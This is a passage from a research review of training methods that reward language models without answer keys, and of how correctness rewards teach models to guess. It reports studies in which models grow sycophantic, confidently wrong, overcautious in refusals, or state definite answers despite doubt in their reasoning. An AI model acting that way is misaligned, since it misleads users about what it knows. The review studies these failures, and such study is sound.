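
Some results from He and colleagues support the objection. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer before training was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training on the vote then rewarded almost only wrong answers, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition set rose a little. The model can't have learned correct solutions from those labels. It may have learned to present answers in the expected form, or to give its most common answer more consistently, which helps on any new question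 where that answer is right.

OctoThinker, a descendant of Llama, doubled its accuracy under the vote. But before training it scored only 8.6% on MMLU's science questions, where guessing among the four options would have given 25%. A good part of its improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer at all, so the result may not answer the objection.

Still, the reward matters. Tan and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-Math model with a reward based on its own verdicts about its answers, and accuracy fell from 25.7% to 13.4%. Their arithmetic experiment also suggests that the reward matters, because accuracy fell as they corrupted more of the rewards. The model couldn't have memorised the answers in pretraining, since the researchers had generated the problems themselves.

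The objection weakens comparisons with untrained models more than comparisons with true labels. Any improvement that occurs regardless of the reward should appear in both training runs, so it can't explain why true labels did better. To measure how much the vote contributes, researchers need to train a third copy of the same model on random rewards.

### Which faults have researchers measured?

These experiments directly measure only one of the three faults, overconfidence. The share of samples that agree with the vote is a measure of the model's confidence, which researchers can compare with its accuracy. In one of He and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5 1.5B agreed with itself almost 100% of the time by step 180. By step 200 almost none of its rewards were correct, which means the model was almost fully confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

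Milder training doesn't necessarily have this effect. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) measured expected calibration error (ECE). They had the model generate ten answers per question and ranked them by its confidence, defined as the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. They then trained the model on these rankings, using either PPO with a reward model or DPO. The table shows ECE in percentage points, calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

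| Model and test | Untrained | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, simple arithmetic problems | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school maths | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2, simple arithmetic problems | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2, grade-school maths | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2, easy science questions | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2, common sense | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |

Van Niekerk and colleagues say that their method improves calibration. PPO lowered ECE in four of the six comparisons, but DPO raised it in five. The largest improvement was for Gemma 2 on the easy science questions. Gemma 2 answered 97% of these correctly before training, so overconfidence could have accounted for at most 3 points of its ECE of 16. The rest must have been underconfidence, which a reward for confidence should reduce.

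The maths tests also included PPO with a reward model trained on preferences. Expected calibration error rose in all four comparisons and was always higher than with the confidence reward. A single round of training on the model's confidence can therefore do less harm to calibration than preference training. Unlike the live vote, it uses rankings from a frozen model, so they don't change as the model being trained grows more confident.

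The link to hallucination is an inference, because these studies used maths, science and common-sense questions, where a wrong answer usually reflects bad reasoning, not an invented fact. If someone applied the vote to birthdays that a model doesn't know, some date would come out slightly ahead by chance, and training would turn it into a fixed answer. The model would be wrong about as often as before, but it would no longer give different dates when asked repeatedly, so users would lose a sign that might have alerted them to the invention. The vote also may not reward "I don't know". Shafayat and colleagues count only samples from which they can extract a final answer, so an admission of ignorance outside the answer format can't win.

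The link to sycophancy is even less direct, because maths problems contain no user opinion to agree with. If the prompts did contain opinions, the vote would strengthen whichever response was already more common, agreeing with the user or correcting them. Van Niekerk and colleagues saw a comparable effect on caution when they trained Gemma 2 on its own confidence. Training on prompts that test for excessive refusals made the model more overcautious. After training on maths or common-sense questions, its answers to the same prompts were about as good as before, as judged by GPT-4o.

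## Can consistency across prompts and claims make a model more truthful?

A majority vote can't show that a model would answer differently if the user voiced an opinion, or that it accepts two contradictory claims. Researchers have tried to use both kinds of inconsistency without an answer key. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way when a prompt changes in ways that should not matter. Other methods search for a set of true-or-false labels that are consistent with one another, or compare each answer with the model's prediction of its other answers.

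### Ignoring the user's opinion

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, start with a clean question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and record the model's own answer. They then add a misleading cue, such as "I think it's Sydney", and fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer anyway:

loss = average of −log p(answer to the clean prompt | prompt with the cue).

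The method uses the SFT loss on examples the model writes itself. Training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. The method needs a version of the prompt without the cue, which doesn't always exist. For example, every multiple-choice question lists its options in some order, so there is no cue-free prompt for training against a bias towards the first option.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method on newer models and added a version that trains the model's internal activations instead of its answers:

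loss = average of ‖h(prompt with the opinion) − h₀(clean prompt)‖².

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers all layers and the tokens in the ending that both prompts share.

Both versions trained on science and reasoning questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. Each cell in the table gives the MMLU results before training, after training on answers and after training on activations.

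| Model | Picks the user's wrong answer | Accuracy with no opinion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 51% / 38% / 36% | 61% / 62% / 59% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 30% / 20% / 18% | 77% / 79% / 78% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38% / 26% / 27% | 66% / 66% / 67% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 32% / 21% / 20% | 81% / 82% / 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 14% / 11% / 13% | 90% / 89% / 88% |

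Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes pick the suggested wrong answer by mistake. The smallest Gemma gets 39% of the questions wrong, so if its errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time. When Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into this model as it read the user's opinion, it picked the suggested answer 14% of the time, close to that 13%. Training removed only a third to two fifths of the avoidable agreement.

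The choice of objective mattered too. Irpan and colleagues also ran DPO on Gemini, with its answer to the clean prompt as preferred and its answer to the opinionated prompt as rejected. This raised Gemini's sycophancy from 14% to 27%.

The user's suggestion was always wrong in these tests, so they can't show whether the trained models still accept a correction when the user is right. A model that had only learned to distrust suggestions would score well. The recorded answer can also be wrong. If a model wrongly says "Sydney" without any suggestion and the user then suggests Melbourne, training reinforces the answer "Sydney". Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes good behaviour on clean prompts.

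Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested models for which that assumption may fail. They first fine-tuned models on maths conversations in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. This taught the models to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training then increased this sycophancy by an average of 10 points when it targeted answers and 19 points when it targeted activations, though only the 19-point increase was statistically clear. Sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs that targeted answers and 2 of the 20 that targeted activations.

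Africa and Mani attribute this to their models already being sycophantic on clean prompts, a fault the training then copied. That is hard to reconcile with their example of a clean prompt, which asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no claim to agree with. Across all the consistency methods they tried, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. The danger may therefore be greatest for developers who apply consistency training before other post-training.

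### Looking for truth in a model's activations

If a statement is true, its negation is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this rule to look for what a model knows, whatever it says. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's activations on each text and assigns it a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts only the probe, and uses no labels:

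loss = average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises indecision. A probe that gives both texts 50% has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives them 90% and 20% has a loss of 0.05.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth can also minimise this loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged but reverses every verdict, so researchers have had to use labelled examples to decide which direction means "true".

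The proof doesn't show that training will find these other probes, or that a simple probe can represent them all. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried the method on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. When the researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" instead, many probes learned to tell those words apart.

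### Labels that predict one another

Many sets of labels are free of contradictions, so Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. (The first author, Jiaxin Wen, also led the earlier study of persuasive errors.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for labels that a base model can predict from one another. It gives a labelled dataset the score

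U = α · (sum over examples of log P(label | example, all the other labelled examples)) − contradictions.

To calculate P, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and read off the model's probability for the remaining label. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as "true means mathematically correct". Without the rule against contradictions, for example against labelling two different answers to one problem "true", giving every example the same label can also score well.

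Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest U.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks over time. Early in the search it can therefore abandon a poor set of labels.

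The repairs in step 3 matter because the penalty for contradictions is weak. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice. One pair then lowers the score no more than a drop in a single label's probability from 90% to 86.5% does.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it produced. The table shows the resulting accuracy for Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter model for maths and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

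| Task | Model's own labels | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) | not reported |

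On the blog posts, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have exposed the model to many errors. The result for helpful replies is less impressive because the test counted the majority view of four people as correct, while each human training label came from one person. The model's own labels may therefore have matched the majority view more often than a single rater's labels did, without being more truthful.

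Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the Claude 4 Sonnet base model. They trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as highly overall as one trained with human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. This comparison depends on the scoring model's preferences. On a benchmark with known better answers, the reward model trained on Claude 4 Sonnet's labels was less accurate on average than one trained on the same number of human labels.

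### When coherence finds something other than truth

A base model can produce useful labels only for a distinction it has already learned. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

Even when a model represents the right distinction, another one may be more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, had Llama 3.1 8B judge pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. On politicians' statements,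 most methods sorted claims by political leaning even when the model was prompted to judge which were factually correct.

These methods can also be overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer and should all get middling scores. Nearly all the variance in scores should therefore come from the maths. But maths accounted for less than 60% of it for every method that used no labels from the task itself, so these methods scored value judgements about as decisively as maths solutions.

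Canavan and colleagues used a method that needs less compute instead of Internal Coherence Maximization, whose accuracy it had matched in earlier work. The method repeatedly gives the model its own labels as examples. Mutual prediction may offer some protection, but there is little reason to expect it to solve the problem, since the labels "Alice agrees" and "Alice disagrees" also predict one another.

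A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), treats coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of behaviours. On this view, the method favours whatever pretraining made likely, so its success depends on how good the pretrained model is. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training on the method's own labels produced better models than training on labels with the same number of randomly placed errors, probably because the method's errors matched the model's existing understanding. The method could therefore label a set of popular myths as true if they support one another.

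### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use it as a training reward, with 64 responses from one model taking the place of the people surveyed. Each response earns

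reward = log(actual share of its answer / predicted share of its answer) − KL(actual shares ‖ its own prediction).

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the predictions in the group. The KL term penalises a response for predicting the group badly.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model whether that's right. The model answers "yes" in 60% of the sampled responses and "no" in 40%. For simplicity, assume that it makes the same prediction in every response.

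| Predicted share of "no" | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.28 | +0.42 |
| 55% | +0.24 | −0.36 |

A majority vote would reward "yes" in both rows. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards the correct minority answer in the first row, but it rewards the sycophantic answer in the second because the predicted share of honest answers was higher than the actual share. The method therefore depends on accurate predictions.

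Honest answers tend to be surprisingly common because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Suppose that either 80% or 20% of honest responses will be "no", and that both cases are equally likely. A respondent whose honest answer is "no" should then predict 68% for "no", and one whose honest answer is "yes" should predict 32%. If the true share is 80%, the geometric mean of the predictions is only 58%, so "no" is more common than predicted and earns a reward. This calculation doesn't depend on whether "no" is correct, so if 80% of respondents honestly believed a myth, the myth would earn the reward.

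Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one in a very large group, provided the responses resemble those of rational survey participants. They don't prove that training reduces sycophancy. A group that always states the opposite of its belief would also score as high as an honest group.

They tested the reward on SmolLM3, with 800 true-or-false questions for training and 100 for testing. When the user stated an opinion, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. When the prompt contained no opinion, accuracy fell by 2 points. Rewarding answers that matched an answer key gave similar results and left accuracy unchanged when the prompt contained no opinion, so this test gave little chance to see whether either reward can correct the model's own mistakes.

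The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions still reduced sycophancy by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have contributed, because it told the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. Rewarding only the answers made the model collapse to a single answer.

The benefit also varied between models. Under an ordinary prompt, sycophancy rose slightly in Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It fell in Phi-3, but the researchers picked that model's checkpoint by hand because their usual rule had selected a collapsed one. When correct answers are available, SFT on prompts with invented user opinions takes much less computation. It cut SmolLM3's sycophancy to 1% with about one eightieth as much.

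### Which of these can correct a wrong belief?

Consistency training across prompts can only teach a model not to change its answer because of a user's remark. The training target is the model's own answer to the same prompt without the remark, so if the model holds a mistaken belief, training makes it harder to correct. Some Gemma models became slightly more accurate, but this may reflect practice with multiple-choice questions, since the training supplied no new information about which answers were right.

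Contrast-consistent search doesn't change the model. It might show that a model's activations distinguish truth from falsehood better than its answers do, but a developer would still have to train the model on the method's predictions to correct those answers.

Internal Coherence Maximization has the best evidence that it can correct wrong answers. Before the search, the base models judged the maths solutions and the helpfulness of replies no better than chance. Afterwards, they judged the maths solutions nearly as well as models trained on true labels, and helpfulness better than models trained on human labels. The examples let the model use what it knew about related questions to judge each answer. This can correct a mistake that conflicts with the model's other knowledge, but not one that is consistent with it.

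The Bayesian Truth Serum could also correct a common mistake if the right answer were a minority view but more common than predicted. So far, the evidence shows only that it can make a model resist a user's opinion.

None of these methods can supply a fact the model lacks, such as a stranger's birthday. In such cases, the model needs either an outside source or an incentive to answer "I don't know".

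## Does rewarding correct answers teach a model to guess?

Rewarding a model for matching an answer key can correct a mistake that most of its samples share, which rewarding agreement among the samples can't do. But RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", which may teach models to guess.

### What a guess is worth

If an answer has a probability p of being right, it earns on average

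p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

"I don't know" always scores 0, so a guess has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being correct. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has an expected score of only 1/365, but that is still better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any grader that gives each response either 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and accepts at least one response. Their proof, which they call trivial, is that even if a model is very unsure which response the grader accepts, at least one must have some chance, so giving that response beats abstaining.

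Training doesn't necessarily reach the best policy, and how strongly it pushes the model towards that policy depends on p. Suppose a model guesses half the time and abstains half the time on a set of questions it can't tell apart. By the closed form above, training multiplies the odds of guessing by e^(β·p). The table shows the result with β set to 10, which is fairly strong optimisation.

| Chance that a guess is right | Share of guesses before | Share of guesses after |
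|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 50% | 51% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99% |

The reward therefore strongly encourages guesses that often succeed and barely affects hopeless ones.

The algorithm that Wei and colleagues used leads to a similar result, because it scores each sampled answer against its group's average. If at least one answer in the group is correct, every "I don't know" scores below average and becomes less likely, and if none is correct, nothing changes. Direct updates can therefore only reduce abstention. Eight random guesses at a birthday include the right date about 2% of the time, compared with 90% for a question with four options. If RLVR makes a model invent birthdays, the model has probably generalized from questions where guessing worked.

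### Do benchmarks keep the habit alive?

Developers could penalize errors or reward "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do so, because the tests used to compare models also reward guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks the second model higher. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the first would still score 60 and the second would drop to about 40.

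Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the software-repair test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these graders may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

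They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They propose changing the main benchmarks by adding a confidence threshold t to each question's instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and an error would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of 0 restores ordinary grading. Some school and university entrance exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

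Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A user brainstorming ideas may welcome a guess that would be dangerous in a medical answer. If the test doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, the choice of penalty can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores better. With a stated threshold, one model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

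This argument explains why a developer might tolerate guessing, but the 2025 paper doesn't test whether benchmarks have this effect on released models. Ten benchmarks are also a small sample, and developers can use private tests with other scoring rules. In principle, a developer could preserve a model's benchmark scores by training it to guess when a prompt asks for its best guess and to abstain otherwise. The proposal itself relies on models being able to follow such instructions. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a model can still raise its expected score by guessing whenever its search fails to find the answer.

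### Abstention falls during training

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and evaluating them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered from memory in one setting and also received retrieved documents in the other. The table shows averages over the four sets before and after training with the plain correctness reward. Abstention rates are calculated by subtracting the percentages of right and wrong answers from 100%.

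| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 22.7% → 28.6% | 61.4% → 70.6% | 15.9% → 0.8% | 27% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1% → 36.7% | 53.1% → 63.3% | 14.8% → 0.0% | 38% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6% → 47.9% | 46.5% → 50.1% | 14.9% → 2.0% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7% → 52.2% | 54.1% → 47.7% | 8.2% → 0.1% | 41% → 52% |

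Abstention almost disappeared in all four cases, as the expected-value argument predicts. When Llama answered from memory, its answers were no more reliable than before. It gave more of them, and about two thirds of the net increase was wrong answers.

The last row is an exception to the claim that rewarding correct answers increases hallucination. With documents to read, Llama stopped abstaining but still made fewer errors, evidently because training improved its use of the documents enough to more than offset the extra guesses. Its error rate fell by 4 to 12 points on three question sets but rose slightly on MuSiQue, the hardest. On a group of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained on correctness was wrong nearly every time, even with documents.

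SFT on the correct answers eliminated abstention, as RLVR did, but it left both models with a higher error rate than RLVR in both settings. When answering from memory, for example, Llama got 75.2% of the questions wrong after SFT and 63.3% wrong after RLVR. Both methods teach a model always to answer, but RLVR can only reinforce correct answers that the model already gives some of the time. SFT also trains the model on answers it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues found harmful.

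### Questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied questions for which no definite answer is justified, unlike answerable questions, where a guess may be right. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem had a solution, so writing this never earned a reward.

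To make unanswerable problems for testing, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini take existing problems and remove a necessary detail or make it vague. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so it has several solutions. A model trained in the ordinary way made up the missing condition. It assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which would be right if they ran from 27 to 44.

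Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a separate set of unanswerable maths problems written by people before training, and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell for the other models, although some had seldom refused before. After training, none of the four refused more than 2% of the problems altered by o3-mini, or more than 16% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

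These rates count only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so they could miss a model that explained in other words why the problem had no solution. Shi and colleagues also trained models with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those. With the rest of the setup unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable problems written by people, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 90% to 85%. Whether reinforcement learning suppresses refusals therefore depends on whether refusing ever earns a reward.

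The same model refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, although this training had covered only maths. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. They did not report how often it refused factual questions that do have answers, so it may have become more likely to refuse factual questions in general.

### Do reasoning models abstain less?

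Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers often train them with RLVR. The extra thought might help them notice that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, a user gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

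Their comparison of Tülu 3's checkpoints gives the most direct evidence about RLVR. Abstention mostly increased during SFT and DPO, then fell after RLVR. The results were consistent at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The RLVR stage used maths problems and instructions that a program could check, so either the new data or the new reward could have caused the fall. On questions with missing details, abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions.

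The study's best-known figure is a 24% average fall in abstention in reasoning models. It comes from comparing two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants their developers started from. This is weak evidence about RLVR, because the developers trained both models by SFT on reasoning written by other models. The two may have imitated a habit that RLVR had produced in those models, or their training examples may all have ended in a definite answer. The result does show that training a model to reason can make it abstain less, even on the maths and science questions where reasoning helps most.

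More reasoning did not fix this. As Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model became more accurate, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable maths problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

Reasoning models often detect the problem. Their chains of thought expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can tell to some extent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without making them much more likely to abstain when they should answer. At least part of the fault therefore lies in how the models act on their uncertainty.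 The measurements are approximate, because a small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

### What happens to confidence?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a correctness reward and measured its confidence from token probabilities during training. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence became less useful for judging which answers to trust.

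Ordinary ECE can fall just because accuracy rises. A version that measures overconfidence, by counting only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This result comes from one model and 30 problems, each sampled eight times, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the form of the reward. On a given question, the average reward equals the total probability of all correct responses, so the model gains nothing by putting probability on any other response. A model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns just as much as one that picks a single correct response, so their claim that every optimal solution puts all its probability on one correct response is too strong. But the reward still favours certainty about the final answer, which can make a calibrated model overconfident in the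 same way that preference training can.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon got a different result in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models with either SFT or RLVR and tested them on common-sense questions and on judging whether prompts were safe. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the final decision, such as "B" or "Safe". The table shows two of the models on CommonsenseQA. A model's average confidence can be no higher than its accuracy plus its ECE.

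| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Before | 67.5% | 0.30 | 97% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | SFT | 68.6% | 0.07 | 76% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | RLVR | 73.7% | 0.24 | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | Before | 80.5% | 0.17 | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 81.3% | 0.06 | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | RLVR | 83.8% | 0.15 | 99% |

RLVR lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test, which is evidence against the claim that it always damages calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to higher accuracy. The models' confidence was near its maximum before and after RLVR, so it had little room to rise as accuracy improved. Leng and colleagues' Llama model improved in the same way under PPO.

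To find out why confidence stayed so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before training. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 99%. RLVR reinforces some of a model's own responses over others, and there were almost no moderately confident responses for it to reinforce.

They then replaced the model's reasoning about a question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92 to 100% of cases, and was again almost certain of it. The last token apparently copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability depends on how clearly the preceding text points to an answer, and is little evidence of whether that text is right.

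This finding also weakens the comparison between SFT and RLVR. The SFT models stated their decision immediately, so the probability of the decision token had to reflect any doubt about the question. The RLVR models reasoned first, so any doubt would have affected which line of reasoning they wrote. Sampling several responses and measuring how often they agree might reveal that doubt. SFT's large advantage in the table may therefore come partly from answering without reasoning, and not only from the training objective.

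### How often do released models guess?

In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that are now old, had high error rates on questions about people. Shi and colleagues cited this report as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. Later that year, when OpenAI announced the work by Kalai and colleagues, it said that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less, especially when reasoning. If so, reasoning doesn't have to increase hallucination, but OpenAI was describing its own product, and GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

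A single hallucination rate can be misleading, because a model can lower it by learning more or by abstaining more. The website Live in the Future lists second-hand results for three models from 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

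GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, which is about 37% of all questions, and gave no definite answer to about 6%. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website reports a ratio of 1.51 because it treats 86% as a share of all questions, which can't be correct because 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%. The website also lists an accuracy of roughly 57% for both of the other models, the same number as their scores on an unrelated index in the same table. This may be a copying error, so their overall error rates are uncertain.

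Newer models have replaced all three, and these figures need checking against the original results. If they are roughly right, models whose developers compete on the same public benchmarks still differ greatly in how often they guess. Benchmark scoring may encourage guessing, but developers evidently still have considerable freedom to train a model that abstains.

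## Can a reward for truth also make a model admit doubt?

The plain correctness reward suppresses "I don't know" because it gives an admission of ignorance the same score as a mistake. A developer with an answer key can change this by penalizing errors more than abstentions, or by having the model state its confidence and scoring that confidence against whether the answer was correct.

### When is an answer worth giving?

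Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and "I don't know" earns a points. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p) · w on average. This is more than a only when

p > (a + w) / (1 + w).

If a is 0 and w is t/(1 − t), the right-hand side equals t, the threshold that Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state with each question.

A model trained with one fixed penalty learns one level of caution. If each training prompt included its own threshold, the model could learn to adjust its caution to match, and users could then choose the level they want.

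### A penalty in training

TruthRL, the three-level reward of Wei and colleagues (1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer), sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. The training algorithm estimates this chance from a group of sampled answers, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. "I don't know" scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. If eight samples include two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average is −3/8, so training makes "I don't know" more likely. Under the plain reward, the two right answers would have made it less likely.

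The table compares results for the plain reward and the three-level reward, averaged over the same four sets of factual questions as before. The models, training questions and algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the differences.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 28.6% → 18.6% | 70.6% → 12.9% | 0.8% → 68.5% | 29% → 59% |
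| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 36.7% → 31.0% | 63.3% → 20.5% | 0.0% → 48.5% | 37% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 47.9% → 37.6% | 50.1% → 14.6% | 2.0% → 47.8% | 49% → 72% |
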